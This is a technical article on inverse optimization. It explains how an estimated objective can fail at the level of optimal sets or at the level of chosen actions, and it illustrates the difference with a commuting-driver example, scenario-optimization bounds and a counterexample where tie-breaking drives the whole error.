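# Set-level and action-level error when a decision-maker's objective is estimated from observed choices

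## Two ways an estimated objective can be wrong about the next decision

Inverse optimization is a branch of operations research that takes decisions someone has already made and looks for an objective under which they are the best choices. Ordinary optimization works in the other direction, computing the best decision from a given objective and constraints.

Suppose an observer wants to know how many minutes a commuting driver would give up to save a euro. The observer cannot see this directly, only which routes were open each morning, how long each took, what toll each charged and which one the driver chose. If the driver declines to pay three extra euros for a motorway that saves two minutes, a euro must be worth at least forty seconds to that driver. Observing more mornings narrows the estimate further, and the observer can then use it to predict or copy the driver's next choice.

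The field's standard formulation, from Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization* (2001), starts with a feasible solution and a cost vector under which it might not be optimal, and seeks the smallest change to the costs that would make it optimal. Ahuja and Orlin credited the earlier interest in such problems to Burton and Toint, who in 1992 and 1994 studied how to recover the travel times of seismic waves through blocks of rock, on the assumption that the waves take the quickest path. In their survey *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) separate design problems, such as setting tolls so that drivers take the routes a planner wants, from estimation problems, where the aim is to learn a decision-maker's objective from behaviour. Learning the commuting driver's objective is an estimation problem. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) also worked on estimation in *Inverse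 Optimization for Routing Problems*, where they learned the preferences of human delivery drivers from thousands of real routes in an Amazon research challenge. Their model's score would have placed second against the 48 finalists.

An estimated objective can mispredict the driver's next route in two ways. It may rank the route the driver actually takes below another, or it may rate that route as tied for best while the tie-breaking rule picks a different one. Someone who sees only the predicted and actual routes can't tell these errors apart, but a guarantee against one does not rule out the other.

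### Contexts, scores and optimal sets

The *expert* is the decision-maker whose objective is to be estimated. A *context*, written s, is the situation in which one decision takes place. It fixes which actions are available and what *features* they have, and it comes at random from a fixed distribution. The features of action a in context s form a list of numbers ψ(s, a). A *parameter* θ is a list of weights of the same length, and the score of an action is the inner product

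⟨θ, ψ(s, a)⟩,

which means each feature times its weight, added up. The expert's own parameter is θ* and the estimate is θ̂. The score has to be linear in the weights but not in the raw data, since a feature can be a square or a product of other quantities. Much of the literature minimises a cost where this notation maximises a score, and a change of sign turns one into the other.

The *optimal set* holds every action that scores highest:

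Opt(s, θ) = { a available in s : ⟨θ, ψ(s, a)⟩ ≥ ⟨θ, ψ(s, b)⟩ for every b available in s }.

This set often has one member. When it has several, a *tie-breaking rule* picks one of them, written pick(s, θ). We assume throughout that the expert's own optimal set has exactly one member, a*(s), in every context. Handling an expert who is indifferent between actions would require a different notion of error.

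Suppose the driver has three routes: a motorway with a €5 toll, a bridge with a €2 toll and a free back road. There are three kinds of morning.

| Morning | Probability | Motorway (€5) | Bridge (€2) | Back road (free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 30 min | 32 min | 42 min |
| Rain | 20% | 30 min | 36 min | 45 min |
| Roadworks | 10% | 30 min | 38 min | 41 min |

The features are minutes and euros, both with a minus sign because the driver wants less of each. The weight on minutes is fixed at 1, and w is the weight on euros, so the best route has the smallest value of minutes + w × toll. For this driver w is 3, so a euro counts as much as three minutes. On an ordinary morning the values for the three routes are 45, 38 and 42, and the driver takes the bridge. In the rain they are 45, 42 and 45, and the driver takes the bridge again. During roadworks they are 45, 44 and 41, and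 the driver takes the back road.

### What the observed choices pin down

The observer does not know that w is 3. Each observed choice only gives a set of inequalities, and the *feature difference* is the convenient way to write them. For an alternative a, let

δ(s, a) = ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, a*(s)),

the features of the alternative minus those of the expert's action in the same context. The expert's action is optimal under θ exactly when ⟨θ, δ(s, a)⟩ ≤ 0 for every alternative. The *consistency set* collects all the parameters that pass this test on the whole data set:

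C = { θ : ⟨θ, δ(s, a)⟩ ≤ 0 for every observed s and every a available in s }.

The consistency set contains parameters rather than actions. For example, suppose a driver is observed for one week with ordinary and rainy mornings but no roadworks. In the rain, the motorway's feature difference against the bridge is (6, −3), meaning it is six minutes better and three euros worse. This gives 6 − 3w ≤ 0, so w ≥ 2. The back road's inequality on the same morning gives w ≤ 4.5. The ordinary mornings only require w to lie between 2/3 and 5, which doesn't narrow the range further. After that week, the consistency set is the interval from 2 to 4.5, which contains the true value of 3.

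The inequalities allow equality. At w = 2, the motorway and the bridge tie on a rainy morning, but the parameter still counts as consistent because the driver's choice is in the optimal set. If every inequality holds strictly, the expert's action beats every alternative by a positive *margin* in each observed context.

Fixing the weight on minutes at 1 was safe because only the proportions between the weights matter. Multiplying θ by any positive number multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking and the optimal set unchanged. Choice data therefore cannot reveal the scale of θ, and the consistency set is a cone, containing the whole ray through each of its members. Researchers fix the scale by normalising θ. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, restrict θ to vectors of length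 one. Another common choice is non-negative weights that add up to one. Fixing one weight at 1, as with the driver, is slightly more restrictive because it assumes that the driver minds losing time at all.

Normalising also rules out θ = 0, which satisfies every inequality in the definition of C, whatever the data, and gives every action the same score. Averaging separate estimates can produce the zero vector unintentionally. Babier, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation*, give a small example in which two observed decisions, fitted separately, lead to the cost vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which average to zero.

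### Choosing a parameter and choosing an action

Even after normalisation, an interval of weights fits the driver's data, and someone has to choose one number from it. This choice of a parameter from the consistency set happens once, after the data are in, whereas tie-breaking means choosing an action from the optimal set in every context where the estimate leaves a tie. The two are easy to confuse because both take one member from a set whose members all look equally good.

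Many papers study how to choose the parameter. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) first consider accepting any nonzero member of the consistency set, then argue for a more principled choice. One candidate, due to Besbes and colleagues, is the circumcenter, the vector whose largest angle to any member of the set is as small as possible. It protects against the worst possible true parameter but is intractable to compute in general. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues instead propose the incenter, the vector furthest in angle from everything outside the set, which they obtain from a convex program.

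Choosing the action gets much less attention. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) study the related problem of predicting costs before optimizing. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, they at least use separate symbols for the set of optimal solutions and for the oracle, the solver that returns one member of that set. They assume nothing about which member it returns. In practice, the solver may break ties simply by the order in which it searches.

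Whether the parameter is unique is also a separate question from whether the action is unique. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) sets out the geometry for linear programs. A decision at a corner of the feasible region is optimal under a whole cone of parameters, and seeing the same decision again does not shrink that cone. The decision is the only optimal one exactly when the parameter lies in the cone's interior. An observer can therefore be very unsure of the objective but quite sure of the decision. If the parameter lies on the cone's boundary, the observer may know it exactly and still be unable to tell which of several optimal decisions will be chosen.

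Standard ways of fitting the parameter do not detect the difference. The two most common loss functions, as Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi describe them, are the distance from the observed decision to the nearest member of the optimal set, and the gap between the observed decision's objective value and the best attainable value. Both are zero whenever the observed decision is in the optimal set, however many other decisions are also in it. Suppose the observer of the driver picks the lowest consistent weight, w = 2, and breaks ties in favour of the faster route. Both losses are then zero, yet the rule selects the motorway on rainy mornings, even though the data included such mornings.

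### The two errors and the gap between them

Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, gave the two kinds of failure the names set-level mismatch and action-level mismatch. (The paper exists in a May 2026 and a November 2026 version, which differ in their theorems; the definitions here follow the November one.) With "error" for "mismatch", they are:

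Set-level error = P( a*(s) ∉ Opt(s, θ̂) )

Action-level error = P( pick(s, θ̂) ≠ a*(s) )

Both errors are probabilities over a new context s, drawn from the same distribution as the observed contexts, with the estimate held fixed. Set-level error is the probability that the estimate rules out the expert's action. Action-level error is the probability that someone acting on the estimate takes a different action from the expert. In research on bandits, which studies learning by repeated trial among options, the action-level criterion is called best-arm identification.

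An exact relation connects them, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Split the contexts in which the picked action is wrong according to whether the expert's action is in the optimal set of the estimate. If it is not, the picked action must be wrong, because the rule picks from the optimal set and the expert's action is not there to be picked. So every set-level miss is also an action-level miss. What remains are the contexts in which the expert's action was available to the rule and the rule passed it over. Call their probability the *tie error*:

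Tie error = P( a*(s) ∈ Opt(s, θ̂) and pick(s, θ̂) ≠ a*(s) )

The two cases exclude each other and cover everything, so

**action-level error = set-level error + tie error.**

The derivation assumes nothing about the features, the distribution of contexts or how θ̂ was obtained, but it does require the rule to pick from the optimal set. A solver that stops early and returns a nearly optimal action could happen to choose the expert's action when the estimate ranks it second, and the equation would then fail.

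For the driver, with w estimated at 2 and ties going to the faster route, the motorway, bridge and back road come out at 40, 36 and 42 on an ordinary morning, and the prediction is right. In the rain the values are 40, 40 and 45. The driver's choice, the bridge, is in the optimal set, but the tie-breaking rule selects the motorway. During roadworks the values are 40, 42 and 41, so the motorway is the only optimal route and the driver's choice, the back road, is excluded. The roadworks mornings therefore give a set-level error of 10% and the rainy mornings a tie error of 20%, for an action-level error of 30%.

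Other weights from the same consistency set divide the error differently under the same rule:

| Estimated w | Set-level error | Tie error | Action-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2.1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2.2 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 3.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weight 2.2 in the table lies strictly inside the consistency set, so it produces no ties on the kinds of morning the observer has seen. During roadworks, however, the motorway and the back road tie at 41 under this weight. Choosing an estimate strictly inside the set prevents ties in the observed contexts, but a new context adds its own inequalities, and the estimate may lie exactly on the boundary of one of them.

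The tie-breaking rule matters as much as the parameter here. If w stays at 2 but ties go to the cheaper route, the rainy mornings are predicted correctly and the action-level error drops from 30% to 10%, while the set-level error is unchanged. The driver dislikes tolls more than the estimate implies, so whenever the estimate ranks two routes with different tolls equally, the driver prefers the cheaper one. An observer who had overestimated w would need the opposite rule, and one who knew whether their estimate was too high or too low could correct it instead.

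*Regret* measures what a wrong action costs, by the expert's own objective:

regret = ⟨θ*, ψ(s, a*(s)) − ψ(s, pick(s, θ̂))⟩.

Regret is positive exactly when the picked action is wrong, because the expert's best action is unique. With w at 2 and ties going to the faster route, the driver loses the equivalent of three minutes by taking the wrong route on a rainy morning and four during roadworks, or one minute a day on average. More than half of that average comes from ties. Regret depends on the scale of θ*, unlike the two errors, so a regret figure means little until the normalisation is fixed.

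### Why a bound on one is not a bound on the other

The tie error is a probability and cannot be negative, so the set-level error never exceeds the action-level error. Any upper bound on the action-level error therefore also holds for the set-level error. Lower bounds carry over from sets to actions. In the November 2026 version, Fatemi and colleagues show that the set-level error cannot in general fall faster than a certain rate, so the same limit applies to the action-level error.

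An upper bound on the set-level error does not bound the action-level error. If it rained every morning, the estimate w = 2 would have a set-level error of zero, because the bridge is always in the optimal set, but the faster-route rule would choose the wrong route every morning. The excluded parameter θ = 0 also has a set-level error of zero and an action-level error of 100% on the original mix of mornings, because all routes tie and the rule always takes the motorway, which this driver never does. The rainy case shows that normalising the parameter does not prevent the problem. A proof that the set-level error shrinks as observations accumulate, roughly in proportion to the number of weights divided by the number of observed choices, therefore does not show that the action-level error shrinks, however fast the rate, unless something else controls the tie error.

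The same relation can be written as a ratio, which makes it clearer what that something has to do. Let q be the share of wrong actions that are also set-level misses:

q = P( a*(s) ∉ Opt(s, θ̂) | pick(s, θ̂) ≠ a*(s) ).

Every set-level miss is a wrong action, so the set-level error equals q times the action-level error, and whenever q is above zero

**action-level error = set-level error / q.**

With w at 2 and ties going to the faster route, one wrong morning in three is a set-level miss, so q is one third, and dividing the 10% set-level error by q gives the 30% action-level error. If q is zero, all the mistakes come from ties, the set-level error is also zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. When q is positive, the bound on the action-level error depends on how small q might be. Suppose the set-level error is at most 1%. If q is known to be at least a third, the action-level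 error is at most 3%. If q is only known to be at least a hundredth, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Any proportional bound on the action-level error in terms of the set-level error therefore implies a positive lower bound on q, whether or not the theorem that gives it mentions ties.

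## How observed choices bound the set-level error

Suppose the observer always estimates w as the smallest value consistent with the mornings seen so far. An ordinary morning requires w to be at least 2/3, a rainy one at least 2 and one with roadworks at least 2.2. Ordinary and rainy mornings also set upper limits, but the true weight of 3 satisfies all of them, so any lower estimate does too. The estimate is therefore the highest lower limit seen so far, and it excludes the driver's route only on mornings whose lower limit is above the estimate.

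We can bound the set-level error by ranking all possible mornings by their lower limits and marking those with the highest limits until they make up a share of at least ε. A single observation from the marked share brings the set-level error down to ε or less, so the error can exceed ε only if all T observed mornings fall outside it. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^T. With 50 mornings and ε = 0.058, this bound is about 5%, so the observer can be 95% confident that the set-level error is at most 5.8%, without knowing how often it rains.

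Fatemi and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for any number of weights in Proposition 2.1 of the November 2026 version of their paper. With several weights there is no single highest lower limit, so they need a result from another part of optimization.

### Each choice as a random constraint

The inequalities from one context fit into a single constraint on θ:

max over all available a of ⟨θ, δ(s, a)⟩ ≤ 0.

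Each alternative limits the parameters to a half-space, and the constraint is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex. A context counts as one constraint even if it has infinitely many alternatives. The contexts come independently from one distribution, which rules out samples such as five mornings from the same rainy week. Since the expert's action depends only on the context, the constraints are independent random draws too.

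A parameter violates this constraint exactly when some alternative scores higher under it than the expert's action, which is a set-level miss. The set-level error of θ̂ is therefore the probability that it violates the constraint from a new context.

The estimator in Proposition 2.1 is

θ̂ = the parameter in Θ that minimises J(θ) while meeting all T observed constraints.

Here J is a convex function that the observer fixes in advance, and Θ is the normalised set of parameters. Fatemi and colleagues use the squared length of θ for J in their simulations, and the set of weight vectors whose entries add up to one for Θ. Θ has to be convex, so it can't be the set of vectors of length one, which is not convex. Requiring the weights to add up to one works as long as the expert's own weights have a positive sum. Without normalisation, minimising the squared length would return θ = 0.

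A *scenario program* minimises a convex function under randomly drawn convex constraints. Engineers use such programs to make decisions that should work under conditions they can sample but not list. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) gives the example of fitting the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. Three numbers define the strip, and each point constrains them. Whatever distribution the points came from, the strip covers at least 99% of it, except with a probability of about one in 100,000.

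### The bound

Campi and Garatti's theorem concerns the probability that the solution of a scenario program violates a fresh constraint. Applied to the estimator above, with d weights and T observations, it gives

P( set-level error of θ̂ > ε ) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(T, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(T−i),

where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i observations out of T. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d successes in T independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. With d = 1 only the first term remains, and it is the (1 − ε)^T found for the driver.

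Proposition 2.1 works in the other direction, from a chosen failure probability β between 0 and 1 to an error bound ε for which the sum is at most β. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the observations, the set-level error is then at most ε. Here ε bounds the probability of an error in the next context, while β bounds the probability that the observed contexts were too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold.

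The sum has no convenient inverse, so Fatemi and colleagues also use a standard bound on binomial tails to get a simpler form. If T is at least 2(d + log(1/β)), then with probability at least 1 − β

set-level error ≤ 2(d + log(1/β)) / T,

with the natural logarithm. For ten weights, 300 observations and β = 0.1, this is 2 × (10 + 2.30)/300, or about 0.082. Solving the binomial sum numerically gives about 0.047, so the convenience nearly doubles the bound. For the driver, with one free weight, 50 observations and β = 0.05, the exact formula gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), the same 0.058 as before, while the simple form gives 0.16.

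The driver's objective has two features, but d = 1 because the weight on minutes is fixed and only w is free. Similarly, ten weights that must add up to one have only nine free values, so using d = 10 for them is slightly cautious.

Neither form of the bound depends on the number of available actions or the distribution of contexts. Requiring higher confidence raises the bound only modestly. In the example with ten weights, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the simple bound from 8.2% to 11.3%.

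### Why d observations are enough to fix the estimate

The bound depends on the number of weights because at most d observations determine the estimate, however large T is. This follows from Helly's theorem: if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some subcollection of at most d + 1 of them also has no point in common.

Let v be the value of J at the estimate. The parameters in Θ with J below v form a convex set, and no point of that set meets all T constraints, since otherwise the minimum would be lower. By Helly's theorem, some group of at most d + 1 sets, drawn from this set and the T convex constraint sets, has no common point. The group must include the set with J below v, because the constraint sets all contain θ*. The remaining constraints, at most d of them, are therefore enough to keep J from going below v. An observer who saw only those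 contexts would have reached the same estimate.

The average set-level error is at most d/(T + 1). Suppose one of T + 1 contexts is set aside at random and the estimate is computed from the other T. At most d contexts determine the estimate from all T + 1. If the context set aside is not one of them, leaving it out doesn't change the estimate, which therefore satisfies that context's constraint. A violation is possible only if the context set aside is one of them, which has probability at most d/(T + 1). *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives this bound from conformal prediction, a method for building prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate.

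An average does not exclude an occasional very bad estimate. For a guarantee with confidence 1 − β, consider any group of d observations and the estimate they would produce alone. If its set-level error is above ε, the other T − d observations all satisfy it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(T−d). There are C(T, d) such groups, and the actual estimate comes from one of them, so

P( set-level error of θ̂ > ε ) ≤ C(T, d) (1 − ε)^(T−d).

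This bound appeared in scenario theory before 2008. It is loose because it adds up the probabilities of failure for all the groups as if the failures never overlapped. For the strip around 1,650 points, it gives an upper bound of 48.4 on a probability, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Campi and Garatti avoid the waste by first treating problems in which exactly d constraints always determine the solution. Exactly one group of d among the T observations then determines the solution, so the probabilities that each group does so must add up to one for every T from d upwards. Only one distribution of the error satisfies all these equations, and under it the solution from d constraints alone has a violation probability of at most α with probability α^d. Integrating over this distribution gives the binomial sum as an equality. Campi and Garatti show that the sum remains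 an upper bound for all other convex problems.

| Upper bound on the set-level error | d = 10, T = 300, β = 0.1 | d = 1, T = 50, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, d/(T + 1) | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Binomial sum | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Simple form | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| Counting groups of d | 14.1% | 13.1% |

Often fewer than d observations determine the estimate, and the observer can find out how many by solving the program. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), a software toolbox for scenario programs, implements a later bound that uses this number. With 300 observations and β = 0.1, the bound is about 3.1% if three observations determine the estimate and 6.7% if ten do. For ten weights, it is lower than the bound that uses d when few observations determine the estimate, and higher otherwise.

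### When the guarantee does not apply

If there are fewer observations than weights, the binomial sum covers every possible number of successes, so it equals one for every ε. No ε brings it below β, and the proposition gives no bound, because every observation may have been needed to fix the estimate, leaving none to test it. The proposition first gives a bound at T = d, but the bound is weak. With ten observations and ten weights, the set-level error is at most 98.9% with 90% confidence. In this example, the simple form gives a bound only from T = 25, because it exceeds 100% for smaller T.

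The minimiser of J must also be unique. The argument from Helly's theorem shows that d observations fix the minimum *value* of J, but they fix the parameter only if the minimiser is unique. If J had many minimisers and the solver chose among them according to the order of the data, a new observation that the current estimate already satisfied could change the estimate, and all T observations might matter. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, call a method *stable* if such an observation never changes the estimate.

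Uniqueness is easy to ensure. A strictly convex J, such as the squared length, has only one minimiser. If J has several, Campi and Garatti take the one with the smallest length, and Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, suggests taking the first in lexicographic order. These rules choose between parameters and do not break ties between actions.

Calafiore also criticises the 2008 theorem for assuming that every draw of constraints has a solution, an assumption that fails in many engineering problems. Here, as long as the expert never makes a mistake, the expert's own parameter satisfies every constraint, so the program is always feasible. If the driver once takes a route that is not optimal under any weight, no parameter satisfies all the constraints and the program has no solution.

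### The classical route through classification

In an appendix, Fatemi and colleagues use learning theory to bound the set-level error in another way. They treat each parameter as a classifier that labels a pair of a context and an action "yes" if the action is in the optimal set under that parameter, and "no" otherwise. Every observed pair should be labeled "yes", and the consistency set contains exactly the parameters that do this. A parameter's set-level error is then the probability that it wrongly labels a new choice by the expert "no".

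The standard measure of how flexible such a family of classifiers is, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible combination of yes and no. If it is a finite number D, then with probability at least 1 − β every consistent parameter has a set-level error of at most a constant times

( D log(T/D) + log(1/β) ) / T.

The scenario bound lacks the classification bound's factor log(T/D), which is 3.4 when D = 10 and T = 300 and grows slowly with more observations. It also replaces D with the number of weights, which is easier to know. If every context has just two actions, each constraint is a half-space, and by Calafiore's count D is about the number of weights. With more alternatives, the constraints can take more complicated shapes, and D can be much larger. Berger and Jungers construct a convex scenario program with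 only two variables and an infinite VC dimension. The scenario theorem applies to this program with d = 2, but the classification bound is useless.

In exchange, Proposition 2.1 covers only the minimiser of J, whereas the VC bound covers the whole consistency set. The observer has to choose J before seeing the data. Every consistent parameter minimises some convex J, so choosing J afterwards would let the observer pick any consistent parameter. The proposition gives no guarantee for other consistent parameters, even one that a traffic expert finds more plausible.

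For the driver, covering every consistent weight loosens the bound only slightly. A weight below 3 can violate only lower limits and a weight above 3 only upper limits, so the two ends of the consistency interval are the worst cases. Allowing for both doubles the failure probability to 2(1 − ε)^T, which raises the bound after 50 mornings from 5.8% to 7.1%. With more weights, the consistency set can have many corners, and allowing for all of them introduces the logarithm. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, proves a uniform bound of this kind, also with logarithmic factors, for weights whose optimal solution is unique in every observed context.

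### The action picked

Proposition 2.1 does not involve the action that the observer finally picks. Its constraints allow ties, and minimising J tends to produce them. Unless the lowest point of J over Θ is consistent with the data, the constrained minimum lies on the boundary of at least one observed constraint, where another action scores as high as the expert's.

The estimator that takes the lowest weight consistent with the driver's choices does this. Once it has seen a morning with roadworks, its estimate is 2.2 and stays there, because no other kind of morning sets a higher lower limit on the weight. The set-level error is then zero, but the motorway and the back road are still tied at this weight. Under the faster-route rule, the observer can watch the driver take the back road on a thousand mornings with roadworks and will still predict the motorway on the next one.

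## Two contexts and a square of actions: no set-level error, yet the wrong action

The driver's tie at w = 2.2 causes trouble only on mornings with roadworks. Example 1 in Fatemi and colleagues' paper, identical in the May and November 2026 versions, has a tie in every context and a set-level error of exactly zero.

There are two contexts, s = 0 and s = 1, each with probability 1/2. An action is a pair of numbers (a₁, a₂), both between −1 and 1, so the available actions fill a square. It may help to picture two dials. The features are

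ψ(s, a) = (a₁, a₂, s·a₂),

and the expert's weights are θ* = (1, −1, 2), which gives an action the score a₁ + (2s − 1)·a₂. In context 0 this is a₁ − a₂, so the expert turns the first dial all the way up and the second all the way down, choosing (1, −1). In context 1 the score is a₁ + a₂ and the expert chooses (1, 1). Each choice is the only best one, and each scores 2.

Now take the estimate θ̂ = (1, 0, 0), under which an action scores a₁ and the second dial counts for nothing. The expert's choices both have a₁ = 1, so any alternative scores a₁ − 1 relative to them, which is never positive. The estimate therefore fits every data set this expert could produce. Its optimal set is the same in both contexts:

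Opt(s, θ̂) = { (1, a₂) : −1 ≤ a₂ ≤ 1 }.

This is the whole right-hand edge of the square, from (1, −1) to (1, 1), so it always contains the expert's action and the set-level error is 0.

These ties arise because the estimate lies on the boundary of the consistency set. Context 0 requires θ₁ ≥ 0 and θ₂ ≤ 0, and context 1 requires θ₁ ≥ 0 and θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ 0. The estimate meets two of these three distinct conditions with equality, one for each context, and each equality produces a tie. Fatemi and colleagues give this explanation in both versions of their paper, but the May 2026 version also attributes the problem to features that vary "only in a low-dimensional way", which the November version drops. That second explanation doesn't fit the example very well, since the feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) all occur and together span three dimensions. The features don't cause the ties,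 because the first two are the action itself, so different actions never have the same features, and the expert's own weights produce no ties.

### What happens on the edge

Fatemi and colleagues consider only the set-level error. The action-level error depends on which point on the edge the tie-breaking rule picks. If it picks (1, t) in context 0, the value under the expert's objective is 1 − t instead of the maximum of 2, so the regret is 1 + t. In context 1, the same action has value 1 + t, so the regret is 1 − t.

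| Tie-breaking rule | Pick in context 0 | Pick in context 1 | Action-level error | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest a₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Smallest a₂ | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| a₂ = 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Uniformly random a₂ | random | random | 1 | 1 |
| Luckiest | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Unluckiest | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |

All the error in the table is tie error. The random rule has an error of 1 because it picks an end of the edge with probability zero.

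Every rule that ignores the context has a mean regret of 1. For a fixed t, the mean is ((1 + t) + (1 − t))/2 = 1, and it is still 1 if the rule draws t from the same distribution in both contexts. The action-level error of such a rule is at least 1/2, because no single value of a₂ is right in both contexts, and it can be as high as 1. The rule that always sets a₂ to 0 is wrong twice as often as the rule that always picks the largest a₂, but the expert's mean regret is the same under both.

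The estimate is still useful, because getting the first dial right halves the mean regret, which would be 2 for an action drawn at random from the whole square.

A real tie-breaking rule usually can't do better by responding to the context. The solver receives an objective and a set of available actions, and under this estimate both are identical in the two contexts, so a deterministic solver returns the same action twice. According to *Inverse Learning* (2020), solvers faced with ties of this kind in linear programs return an arbitrary corner, or some other point on the edge if they use an interior-point method. A corner gives an action-level error of 1/2 and a point strictly between the corners gives 1, with a mean regret of 1 either way. To apply the luckiest rule, someone would have to know from s what the expert does with the second dial, which is the information the estimate was supposed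 to provide.

The example also works with finitely many actions. If only the four corners of the square are available, (1, −1) and (1, 1) still tie, and every rule that ignores the context has an action-level error of 1/2 and a mean regret of 1.

### More observations, same estimate

An ordinary estimator selects the estimate (1, 0, 0), although it may look contrived because Fatemi and colleagues take it from the consistency set without naming an objective J that would select it. This estimator fixes θ₁ at 1, as they do in a different example (the proof of Theorem 3.2 in the November version), and minimises the squared length of θ. The shortest vector of the form (1, θ₂, θ₃) is (1, 0, 0). Since that vector is consistent with everything the expert does, the estimator returns it for every sample, whatever the size.

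This estimator meets all the conditions of Proposition 2.1, and its set-level error is zero from the start, well below the bound. Even after a million observations, any rule that ignores the context picks the wrong action at least half the time.

The observations do not affect the estimate. A second expert, with weights (1, 1, −2), turns the second dial up in context 0 and down in context 1, but the estimator still returns (1, 0, 0). An observer who fixes a tie-breaking rule before seeing any data will always have mean regrets for the two experts that add up to 2.

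Yet the data distinguish the two experts. Once the observer has seen both contexts, every parameter strictly inside the consistency set has θ₁ > 0, θ₂ < 0 and θ₂ + θ₃ > 0, and so predicts the expert's action perfectly. Ten observations include both contexts with probability 99.8%. An estimator that requires a margin would find one of these parameters, while the shortest vector with θ₁ = 1 stays on the boundary of the set.

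### Why the normalisation matters

Rescaling a parameter does not change how it ranks the actions, but an estimator compares parameters with each other, and the normalisation affects which one is shortest.

Suppose the weights must add up to 1 instead, as in the simulations of Fatemi and colleagues. The expert's weights become (1/2, −1/2, 1), with the same ranking as before. With no data, the shortest vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but context 0 requires θ₂ ≤ 0. The shortest vector that meets this condition is (1/2, 0, 1/2). It also satisfies the conditions from context 1, so it is the estimate once the observer has seen both contexts.

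Under this estimate, an action scores (a₁ + s·a₂)/2. In context 1, the only best action is (1, 1), which is correct. In context 0, the score doesn't depend on a₂, so all actions with a₁ = 1 tie for best again.

| Tie-breaking rule | θ₁ = 1: error | θ₁ = 1: mean regret | Sum = 1: error | Sum = 1: mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest a₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Smallest a₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
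| a₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uniformly random a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Luckiest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unluckiest | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The errors are action-level errors after both contexts have appeared in the data. All regrets use the original scale, θ* = (1, −1, 2). The rule that picks the smallest a₂ is now always right, even though it ignores the context. The rule that picks the largest a₂ does as badly as before.

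The difference arises because, on a plane that misses the origin, the shortest vector is the one at the smallest angle to the plane's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Fixing θ₁ at 1 makes the normal (1, 0, 0), so the estimator selects the consistent direction closest to (1, 0, 0), which is (1, 0, 0) itself. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 makes the normal (1, 1, 1). The normalisation thus acts as an initial guess about the expert, which changes only as much as the data require. A plane perpendicular to θ* would give the right answer, but choosing it would require knowing θ*. In the November version, Fatemi and colleagues similarly note that setting J to the squared distance to θ* would recover the expert exactly.

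However, the second normalisation looks worse by set-level error. If every observation comes from context 1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 for ten observations, the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) satisfies all the constraints. It predicts (1, 1) in context 0 and rules out the expert's action there, so the set-level error is 1/2. With θ₁ fixed at 1, the set-level error is zero for every sample. Comparing the two estimators by this measure would therefore favour fixing θ₁ at 1, even though, once both contexts have appeared, that estimator does no better than the other under any rule in the table and often does worse.

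Requiring non-negative weights that add up to 1 causes a different problem, because it excludes the expert's own parameter, whose second weight is negative. This mistake can't be detected from the data, since (1/2, 0, 1/2) is still allowed and fits every observation. But context 0 requires θ₂ ≤ 0 and the normalisation requires θ₂ ≥ 0, so every consistent estimate has θ₂ = 0, which gives a tie in context 0.

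### The zero objective

In the most extreme case, θ = 0, every action in the square ties, just as all the driver's routes did. The mean regret for the expert in Example 1 can then reach 4 if the tie-breaking rule always picks the opposite corner.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* met this problem early. They study sequences of decisions, where each action affects the next situation, and they infer a reward function from a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used the word "degeneracy" for the fact that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. The zero reward is always in that set. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that it stays there even if the observer can design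 new environments and watch the decision-maker in each one.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to find the reward that best separates the observed policy from the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) restates their program, which maximizes the lead of the expert's action over the next best one, summed over all situations, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The program caps the size of each reward, since otherwise the leads could grow without limit. It allows the zero reward, and Zhu and colleagues show that it returns zero whenever λ exceeds a certain threshold.

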